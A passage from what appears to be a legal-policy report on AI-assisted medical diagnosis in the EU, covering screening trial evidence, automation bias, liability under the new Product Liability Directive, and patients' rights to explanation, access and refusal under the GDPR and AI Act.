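| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure and had significantly higher sensitivity. It did not examine deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, and it tested one product in one country.

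MASAI is strong evidence that patients can benefit from AI and radiologists working together. But the trial measured the result of the whole arrangement, not how often radiologists corrected the software, so it does not confirm the premise behind the legal duties. Radiologists may have missed many of the software's errors, with its correct marks more than making up for them. MASAI also does not support leaving scans unread, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. The trial therefore resembles arrangement A, and its results cannot simply be carried over to arrangement B.

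### AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together

Clinicians and AI together often do no better than one of them alone, which suggests that clinicians do not reliably correct the AI's errors and accept its correct results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors complex written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so doctors who use them in the same way might lose even more of the potential benefit.

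In breast screening, the AI's advantage over a single reader is smaller and comes with more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 NHS mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The software identified 54.1% of those who had or later developed cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites, its scores shifted and they had to adjust the threshold for a suspicious result, so the software still needed local checks despite its good test results.

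*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people make the final decision. In England, two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. One of the two centres in the study sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every proposed recall. The researchers replaced the second reader with the same Google software for 45,602 women and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate.

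Arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 healthy women a false alarm. But sensitivity fell from 65.4% to 49.2%, so about 117 fewer cancers were detected. The AI had correctly recalled 93 of the women with these cancers. Most of their cancers were found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. After arbitration, the AI pathway was about as good as two human readers and took an estimated 40% less reading time, but arbitration removed most of the early detection the AI could have added.

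Not all 93 decisions can fairly be called mistakes. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who saw nothing suspicious at the marked spot was right about that spot. The readers also could not know what would happen over the next three years. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have found more of these cancers, but it would also have brought thousands more healthy women back for tests.

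### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong result or change a correct one to a wrong one. Whether patients benefit depends on how often each happens and on how accurate the first result was. In the French study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings that came from either an AI system or another radiologist. The data allow both kinds of change to be counted across 1,760 readings.

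| First reading | Number | What the second reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| False alarm | 394 | Dismissed 193 |
| Detected cancer | 316 | Wrongly dismissed 13 |
| Correct all-clear | 998 | Raised 55 false alarms |

The second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68, so their review helped overall. It helped much less with cancers, where they found 20 of the 52 missed cases but overlooked 13 that had already been detected.

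In general, review reduces the number of errors only if *d* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of results that the AI gets wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes.

Suppose the chest-scan software is wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans, and the radiologist corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct results. Review then removes 250 errors and adds 190. If the manufacturer improves the software so that it is wrong on only 200 scans, the same radiologist removes 100 errors and adds 196. Review now adds more errors than it removes, even though the radiologist has not become any worse.

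In the French study, the second readers corrected 48% of the errors and made 5% of the correct results wrong. At those rates, they would have added more errors than they removed if less than about 10% of the first readings had been wrong. In practice the rates would change, since readers may trust a more accurate system more and change fewer of its results. The count also treats a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally serious, which they are not to patients. Still, a hospital cannot assume that a reviewer who was useful before an upgrade to the AI system will remain useful after it.

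There is also direct evidence of harmful overrides. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, from October 2026, recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's. When a clinician's initial diagnosis conflicted with the AI's and the clinician rejected the AI's, the final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of 104 cases. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. A rule that only encouraged doctors to disagree more often would therefore be a poor response to automation bias.

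### Liability for following or overriding the AI

A radiologist deciding whether to overrule the software also has to think about being sued. Liability for medical treatment in the EU comes mainly from national law and usually depends on fault, meaning that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. According to Sánchez, while that standard is unsettled for AI, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

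Wrongly dismissing an AI's warning is a more visible mistake than ordering an unnecessary test. If a radiologist dismisses a "suspicious" rating that turns out to be right, the warning remains in the file. Ordering another test after a correct "normal" rating takes some of the patient's time and causes worry, but rarely leads to a lawsuit. One would therefore expect doctors to override "normal" more readily than "suspicious". Patients would get more unnecessary tests, and human review would be less useful for removing false alarms. Sánchez classes the idea that AI leads to more defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

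This also affects how far one can trust the experiments. The arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study worked with old mammograms, so nobody could sue them for overruling the AI. In a real screening programme, they might have kept more of the 93 cancers, along with many more false alarms.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, worry that doctors will be blamed for harm they had no control over. They imagine a clinic that buys fast and accurate software, reduces its doctors' role to checking the output, and gives each doctor more patients because checking takes less time. Most doctors would end up accepting whatever the software suggests. If the software then harms a patient, the doctor, as the formal supervisor, would absorb the blame for faults of the manufacturer or of the hospital that designed the workflow. The paper calls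 such a doctor a "liability sponge", a term it takes from Elish and Hwang.

Patients need someone to answer for a mistake, and both the doctor who signed the report without looking at the scan and the hospital that allowed only six seconds per scan have done something wrong. National courts can often hold the hospital liable for poor organisation, and the AI Act's duty to give overseers the necessary support should strengthen the case for holding it liable once that duty applies.

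The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accept or reject a software recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the software made it. Such records would protect careful doctors and give patients evidence.

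### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

A patient can also claim against the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies through national laws to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which requires the patient to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Lawyers disputed whether software alone was a product under the 1985 directive, but the new one expressly includes software and AI systems.

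Like the old directive, the new one does not require the patient to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The product must be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Three changes make this easier to establish in a case about AI:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
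- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

Under the second rule, a patient seeking compensation could rely on a breach of the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act to establish a defect, for example if a manufacturer sold software that radiologists could not override. For medical devices, this will be possible only from August 2028. Until then, the patient has to rely on the safety requirements of device law.

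Article 13 is the most important provision for the problem of the liability sponge. Under it, someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If defective software leaves a tumour unmarked and a hurried radiologist also overlooks it, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the radiologist, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

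A patient might also argue that the radiologist's mistake was part of the defect. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and after the experiments on automation bias, a manufacturer can hardly claim that it could not foresee radiologists relying on the marks. No court has yet decided such a case under the new directive.

One missed tumour does not prove that the software is defective, because no software or radiologist finds every tumour. The patient would have to show more, such as a miss rate well above the rate the manufacturer stated. The patient must also show that the delay in diagnosis caused an injury, which is difficult if earlier treatment might have failed. If the software was sound but the hospital used it carelessly, the claim falls under national medical law, where the patient usually still has to prove fault.

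### Remedies that researchers have tested

#### Training and explanations

The AI Act relies on training more than on any other remedy. In the trial in Pakistan, wrong advice still influenced doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the training may still have reduced the effect.

Explanations of AI predictions have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

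Written explanations may help clinicians more. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors.

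The study's figures only weakly support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the plain version in 30.6%. The step-by-step version was itself correct more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The format did matter when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses. If the first was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. A list that looks like careful medical reasoning may be more misleading than a single answer.

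#### Warnings about individual cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a more specific warning with 72 doctors trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw a warning made up of ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

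This is the most direct evidence so far that a change in design can reduce the harm from wrong advice. But Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors that all such models tend to make. If the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

A simpler warning is to tell reviewers whose work they are checking. The radiologists in the study by Sossavi and colleagues corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not. They were also about twice as likely to overturn the AI's reading as a colleague's when the two were equally wrong. The experiment covered a limited set of cases, and this extra caution might fade after months of working with software that is usually right.

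#### Reading before seeing the AI's result

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on an AI's wrong advice when they make their own decision before seeing its answer. It calls for tests in other fields.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a practical model from the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This triple reading did better than conventional double reading. It keeps the radiologists' first judgment independent and still lets the AI flag what they missed.

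In the study of ear diseases, clinicians also recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They then corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Without a comparison group that saw the AI's diagnosis first, one cannot attribute this good ratio to the order.

#### Targeted second review

MASAI tested a way to save time in which a radiologist still read every mammogram, but only those with the highest AI risk scores got a second reader. The weakness of this method is that when the software scores a cancer too low, only one radiologist reads the scan, and that radiologist can see the low score.

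*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* indicates how often this could happen. The software version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, only one reader would therefore have examined the scans for more than half of the cancers that screening is most likely to miss.

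## What patients can learn about how an AI result was reached

Since clinicians miss many of an AI system's errors, patients with a surprising result may want to investigate it themselves. They could ask whether the hospital used AI, how the system works in general, or why it gave this particular result. Different legal sources apply to each question, and the answers depend heavily on whether a doctor made the final decision.

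| The patient's question | Main legal sources | Arrangement A (a radiologist reads every scan) | Arrangement B (the software filed the scan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the hospital use AI? | National rules; GDPR; AI Act for Annex III uses | Depends on the country | Yes, under the GDPR |
| How does the system work in general? | GDPR Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | No clear right | Yes |
| Why did it give this result? | GDPR Article 15(1)(h); AI Act Article 86 for Annex III uses | No clear right | Yes, under the GDPR |

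National patient law requires the doctor to explain the diagnosis in any case. But a radiologist can explain why a nodule looks suspicious without knowing why the software marked it.

### What the GDPR requires hospitals to explain

Three articles of the GDPR, in almost the same words, require a hospital to disclose the existence of automated decision-making under Article 22. "At least in those cases", the hospital must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences for the patient. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the hospital collects data from the patient, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets them elsewhere, for example from another hospital, and Article 15(1)(h) when the patient asks.

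Articles 13 and 14 mostly apply in advance, so in arrangement B the hospital would have to tell patients before the scan that the software may decide alone, what it looks for, and that a normal rating ends the investigation. Patients in arrangements B and C therefore have a right to know about the AI in every EU country, even those without rules like the French, Italian and Polish ones.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this sentence also entitles people to an explanation of an individual decision. Sceptics pointed out that Article 22(3) lists human intervention, the right to express a view and the right to contest the decision, but not an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation, and a recital cannot create a right by itself. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 could cover only the system's general functioning, because nobody can explain a decision before it is made,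 and that the same words in Article 15 should mean the same thing.

Supporters replied that people can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is a result to explain, and that they can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. On the sceptics' reading, a patient could learn that the software looks for shadows typical of tumours, but not why it cleared a scan with a visible shadow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores left the question open.

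### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU largely settled the dispute in favour of a right to explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, but lost in 2019.

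CK still did not get a proper explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. When she tried to enforce the 2019 decision, the city of Vienna found that the agency had already done enough. She challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, whose appointed expert thought that she needed her input data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value.

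The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The controller must provide an explanation even when the system is complex.

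The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. CK might have learned, for instance, that she would have passed with a different address.

#### Applying the standard to a filed scan

Suppose the software in arrangement B gives a scan a score of 0.04 and files it, because the hospital sends only scans scoring above 0.10 to a radiologist. The hospital could tell the patient which images the software examined, that it used no other data, and what the score and the threshold were. A leaflet from the manufacturer would not be enough if the hospital had changed the threshold, since the explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied".

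The Court's suggested method is harder to apply to a scan. A credit applicant can understand how a higher income would have changed the result, but a scan consists of a huge number of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to the patient. The hospital could say that a score above 0.10 would have led to a human reading, but this would not explain why the score was 0.04.

#### Trade secrets

A controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a business secret.

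The secrets usually belong to the manufacturer, and a hospital cannot hand over information it never received. The judgment does not address this situation. However, a hospital that bought software without securing the information it needed to answer patients would have a weak excuse, so the purchase contract should require the manufacturer to provide that information.

### When a clinician makes the final decision

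The CJEU limited its ruling to automated decisions under Article 22(1). In arrangement A, the patient can rely on the ruling only by showing that the radiologist followed the software's rating so closely that the rating was in effect the decision.

The words "at least in those cases" allow a broader argument. Articles 13 and 14 require information that ensures fair and transparent processing, and a patient could argue that this sometimes includes the logic of software that only influenced a doctor. The hospital would reply that the legislators could easily have included such software but mentioned only automated decisions. The hospital's reading is closer to the text, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not rule out the patient's.

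In the same judgment, the Court treated the credit profile itself as personal data that CK could obtain through the ordinary right of access, which does not depend on Article 22. By the same reasoning, a patient in arrangement A can ask for the software's rating of the scan, even if the hospital does not have to explain how the software arrived at it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which applies even when a person made the decision. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes, four conditions must be met:

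- The deployer made a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.
- The person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a nurse uses listed triage software and a patient waits five hours with a burst appendix. The hospital might explain that the software put the patient in the lowest category because of a normal temperature and pulse, and that the nurse confirmed this without examining the abdomen. This would reveal the mistake without explaining the software's internal calculations.

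Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. If the software had ranked the patient without human involvement, the GDPR would govern the explanation. Article 86 matters most when a person was involved, because the GDPR is weakest in those cases.

#### Why it leaves out most diagnostic AI

Chest-scan software is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, but Article 86 mentions only Annex III. The omission is probably deliberate, because the legislators evidently distinguished between the two groups elsewhere. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the duties to assign human oversight and monitor the system cover all high-risk systems, but paragraph 11 limits the duty to notify people to Annex III systems.

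Some commentary overlooks that Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. Ankolekar describes software that gives a nodule on a lung scan an 87% probability of being malignant, and argues that the AI Act creates a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of such recommendations. The bioethicist Douglas (2025) quotes Article 86 in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR and AI Act* without mentioning Annex III. As Article 86 is worded, the patient with the nodule has no right to an explanation under it if the software is high-risk only as a medical device.

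The best argument for the broader reading relies on point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including health care. A scan result often determines whether a patient receives treatment, so one could call it an assessment of eligibility. But almost every diagnosis would then be a listed use, and the separate route for medical devices would matter much less.

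The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that ranks patients in emergency departments "without performing clinical assessment medical acts or diagnostic functions". This wording suggests that triage software which also diagnoses counts only as a medical device. If so, patients could lose their right to an explanation when a manufacturer adds a diagnostic function to its triage software.

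The boundary produces odd results in breast screening. According to the same examples, software that public authorities use to suggest mammogram invitations is high-risk under Annex III if it also assesses eligibility. A woman could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86 if she receives no invitation, but not if the image-reading software misses her cancer.

In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, warns of another gap. Article 86 no longer applies if a provider uses the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The danger is smaller in health care because software that evaluates a person's health cannot use this exemption.

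#### When the right starts

Article 86 already formally applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, and the July amendment did not postpone this article. The amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 for Annex III. A patient could argue today that triage software is "listed in Annex III", but a hospital would probably be right to answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

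Hospitals may not owe explanations for older software even after 2027. In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the exception for unchanged older systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

### Access to the medical record

Patients have a much firmer right to see their data than to have an AI result explained. The leading case on access, the CJEU's *FT v DW* (2023), concerned a German dental patient who suspected mistakes in his treatment and asked for a free copy of his records. The dentist wanted to charge him, as German law allowed.

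The CJEU ruled that patients are entitled to a free first copy of their medical records without giving reasons, even if they want the records in order to sue. National law may not make patients pay for this copy merely to protect doctors' economic interests. The copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, including diagnoses, examination results and the doctors' assessments. Patients must receive the full documents if they need them to check or understand the data. The Court warned that a doctor's summary could omit or misstate something important.

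This judgment is useful to a patient whose scan the software misread, because the patient can obtain the images and the radiologist's report and take them to another doctor. A new reading by someone who has not seen the AI's result may reveal more than an explanation of the software would.

#### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation will make access faster. Under Article 3, reproduced in Ringholm's *Right of natural persons to access their personal electronic health data*, patients can see certain priority categories of data online as soon as a provider registers the data in an electronic record system. Access is free, and patients can download a copy. The categories include medical images and the reports on them.

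Member States may delay patients' access to information that could significantly affect their health for a limited time, until a health professional can explain it. A country could use this rule so that patients do not learn of a probable cancer from their phones. Without a delay, patients might see an AI rating in their record before a doctor has discussed it with them.

The European Health Data Space Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lets data protection authorities use fines to enforce patients' rights to access their health data. According to the consultancy BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025), the Regulation starts to apply in March 2027, but some obligations begin only in March 2029 and others, including those for images and imaging reports, in March 2031. The right of access covers data, so it does not entitle patients to an explanation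 of how software produced a result.

#### AI results that a doctor rejected

Suppose the software marks a nodule as 87% likely to be malignant, and the radiologist decides it is an old scar. The report describes a scar and does not mention the software. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a tumour in the same place, and the patient wants to know whether there was a warning.

National law determines what belongs in the medical record. Germany's Civil Code, as the CJEU summarises it in *FT v DW*, requires doctors to record the measures that are professionally essential for current and future treatment, and their results, expressly including examinations and findings. A patient could argue that the software's analysis of the scan is an examination and its output a finding. The radiologist could reply that doctors consider and reject many possibilities without writing them all down, and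 that the software is only an aid to their own reading.

Whether doctors record a rejected AI result should depend on how important it was. A high cancer score at a particular spot seems essential for future treatment, because the next radiologist would want to know about it. A faint mark that the software places on a rib in every tenth scan hardly seems essential. No clear rule requires doctors to record every rejected result, but a hospital would be wise to record serious disagreements with the software.

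The AI Act adds a second source of evidence, the system's logs. Under Article 26(6), hospitals must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. For medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028. German doctors, by comparison, must normally keep records for ten years. In the example, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the log eight months before the tumour was discovered, unless other rules required it to keep the log longer. Logs also differ between products and may not contain each patient's score.

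If the hospital still has the score, it normally has to show it to the patient. The right of access covers all the personal data the hospital processes about the patient, whether in the medical record or in a log. A rejected score is still information about the patient, even if it is wrong. National law can limit this right. In Germany, for example, a doctor may withhold records for significant treatment-related reasons, but not because the score would embarrass the radiologist.

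### What explanation techniques can show

Even when a patient has a right to an explanation, the hospital may be unable to give an accurate one. Douglas distinguishes models that people can follow directly from models that need a separate explanation afterwards. A decision tree is in the first group because anyone can trace its path from one question to the next. Most software that analyses images is too complex to follow this way, so developers explain it with techniques that approximate its behaviour.

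A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Many versions calculate how much the software's score would change if a given part of the image changed slightly. As Ankolekar points out, the map shows where the software found something important but not what it found. A bright patch over a nodule could mean that the software reacted to the nodule's ragged edge, its size or a surgical clip beside it.

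A feature ranking lists the facts that contributed most to a result, for software that uses data such as age or smoking. One common method, Shapley values, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Suppose a model estimates the risk of cancer from only two facts:

| | Small nodule | Large nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 5% | 30% |
| Smoker | 10% | 87% |

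For a smoker with a large nodule, smoking adds 5 percentage points if it is counted first and 57 if it is counted second, an average of 31. Nodule size adds 25 points if counted first and 77 if counted second, an average of 51. Size therefore ranks above smoking, and the two averages together account for the whole rise from 5% to 87%.

The calculation is correct but could easily mislead the patient, who might subtract 31 from 87 and conclude that a non-smoker with the same nodule would have a risk of 56%. The model's estimate for that non-smoker is 30%. The ranking does not show that most of the increase arises only when both facts are present.

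Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the results change, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is readable because it leaves out most of what the model does. Douglas warns that such approximations become less reliable as models become more complex. They can also create misplaced trust. The heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues tested did not reliably protect even clinicians from this.

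The CJEU's suggestion to tell people what would have changed the result avoids part of this problem. It requires only rerunning the model with different data, so the answer describes the model's real behaviour. In the example above, it would give the patient the correct figure of 30%. But for images, someone has to create a realistic scan with a smaller nodule, and the software may react to traces of the editing.

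Douglas concludes that fully automated decisions should be limited to models that people can follow directly. This would make the right to an explanation much easier to fulfil. But he accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate. If a simpler model missed more tumours, patients would get better explanations but worse diagnoses.

### Whether validation evidence is more useful

Some people argue that patients need evidence that a system works more than they need an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and patients still benefited. On this view, a hospital should tell patients how often the software is right for people like them, on scanners like the hospital's. Independent researchers can check such figures, but it is hard for anyone to check whether a heat map accurately shows how the software reached its result.

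This argument is strong for a patient deciding how much weight to give a result, but weaker for one who suspects a mistake. Software that is right in 95% of cases may still have analysed another patient's scan, and no performance figure would reveal this. A patient who learns that the software examined a scan from 3 March can spot the error if they were not in hospital that day.

The most useful explanation of an individual result is often simply which data the system used. The CJEU emphasised this information, and it is what hospitals can provide most reliably. Together with good validation figures, it would usually help patients more than a heat map. When a radiologist has read the scan, the AI Act does not clearly give patients either this information or the validation figures, though the ordinary right of access should at least let them see the scan and the score.

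### Answering the patient with the 87% scan

In Ankolekar's example, the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist has the 87% score and a heat map. Before answering, the radiologist has to find out what the number means. Even if it is meant as a probability, it may be correct only for patients like those on whom the manufacturer tested the software.

Suppose 20% of malignant nodules and 3% of harmless ones receive a score of about 87%. In the manufacturer's test of 1,000 malignant and 1,000 harmless nodules, 200 malignant and 30 harmless ones received this score, so 87% of the nodules with the score were cancer. At most hospitals, a much smaller share of nodules are malignant. The table shows what the same score would mean for 10,000 patients with nodules.

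| Share of nodules that are cancer | Cancers with this score | Harmless nodules with this score | Chance of cancer given the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 150 | 87% |
| 10% | 200 | 270 | 43% |
| 1% | 20 | 297 | 6% |

If only 1% of the hospital's nodules are malignant, about 6 in 100 patients with this score have cancer. The score is still important because it raises the estimated probability of cancer about sixfold, but that probability is far below 87%. If the manufacturer or the hospital has already adjusted the software to local patients, the 87% can be read as the probability of cancer. The radiologist must know whether the software has been adjusted.

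Ankolekar proposes that an explanation for patients should include what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. It should also state which data the software used and what the doctor thinks. In the hospital where 1% of nodules are malignant, the radiologist might say:

> "The software analysed the scan you had on Monday and gave this spot in your right lung a high score. It used only the images, not your medical history. The coloured map shows that the software reacted to this spot, but not exactly why. Of every 100 patients here with a score like yours, about 6 have cancer and 94 don't, so the 87% on the screen is not your chance of having cancer. I've looked at the scan myself. The spot is nine millimetres wide and has a smooth edge, which is reassuring, but it wasn't there two years ago. The software gives more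 false alarms in people with scars from old infections, and you have scars like that. We can repeat the scan in three months, do another type of scan now, or take a sample with a needle. I'd suggest doing the other type of scan now, and I can explain the risks of each option. You can have a copy of the images and the score if you'd like another doctor to look at them."

This takes little more than a minute to say and includes almost nothing about how the algorithm works, but it requires the hospital to know its own figures and the radiologist to have examined the scan.

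Many patients would still find such information difficult to understand. Ankolekar cites a 2024 policy brief in which between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding, judging and using health information. The problem is greater among older people, people with lower incomes or less education, and people in rural areas. Well-educated patients also struggle with probabilities, and too much technical detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor.

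Ankolekar therefore suggests judging explanations by whether patients can use them. After the conversation, the radiologist could ask the patient to say in their own words how likely cancer is and what the options are. If the patient answers "87%", the explanation has failed, even if it was accurate.

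## Refusing AI, asking for a human and contesting the result

A patient may object to an AI result even after a good explanation of it. The objection can take four forms, which have different legal consequences.

| What the patient wants | In the chest-scan example | Legal position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse the intervention | No scan | A firm right under national patient law |
| To refuse the use of AI in it | A scan that only a radiologist reads | No general right |
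| To have a person review the result | A radiologist's reading of a scan the software filed | A GDPR right, but only for solely automated decisions |
| To have the result changed | A corrected report | A GDPR right to contest the same decisions, with no guarantee of success |

Refusing AI, asking for a human and contesting the result are separate claims, and none implies the next. A radiologist who reviews a filed scan may agree with the software, and a patient may want a correction without caring whether a person or another program makes it. In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, focus-group participants wanted both to opt out of AI and to dispute or correct its recommendations.

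### Ploug and Holm's argument for a right to refuse AI

Much of the debate about refusing AI goes back to 2020, when the Danish philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their 2023 paper, *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, describes this as a right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The right does not extend to all equipment that contains AI, so a patient could presumably not insist on a scanner without automatic image sharpening.

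Three concerns support the right. Physicians help patients to work out what they want and to act on it, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and the spread of AI in health care may have harmful effects on society. By 2023, Ploug and Holm considered the right best justified as a protection of the patient as a citizen, which relies on the third concern. One can set out that argument in four steps:

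1. The spread of AI in health care affects society as a whole, not only the patients it helps to diagnose.
2. Citizens should be able to act on their concerns about such changes if the concerns are rational and rest on reasons that other citizens could accept.
3. Patients who have to accept an AI diagnosis are taking part in a change they oppose.
4. Patients should therefore be able to insist that physicians alone diagnose them and plan their treatment.

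For example, a patient might fear that hospitals will stop training radiologists once software reads most scans. Evidence that the software is accurate would not resolve this fear, which is about the future of radiology rather than the patient's own scan.

The second premise makes the right depend on the quality of the patient's reasons. A hospital would have to decide whose political or religious views are rational, whereas medical law lets competent patients refuse treatment for any reason. A right to refuse AI could rest on autonomy instead, but then it would need some other limit, such as the burden on other patients.

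The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Citizens who oppose a new motorway can vote and protest against it, but they cannot demand a separate road. Ploug and Holm could answer that illness leaves patients no way to stay out of the system they object to. That is a good reason to let patients refuse AI when a doctor is available anyway, but a weaker reason to require hospitals to hire one.

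### Worse care, other tools and other patients' time

If AI makes diagnosis more accurate, patients who refuse it will receive worse care. Many respondents in a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, would still let patients reject AI, even when this seemed unwise. Ploug and Holm concede that refusal is a poor protection against AI errors, because it does not correct the inaccuracy or bias behind them and deprives the patient of AI's benefits. They also expect patients to give up the right to refuse as those benefits grow, just as people routinely consent to conditions they have not considered in order to get something they want.

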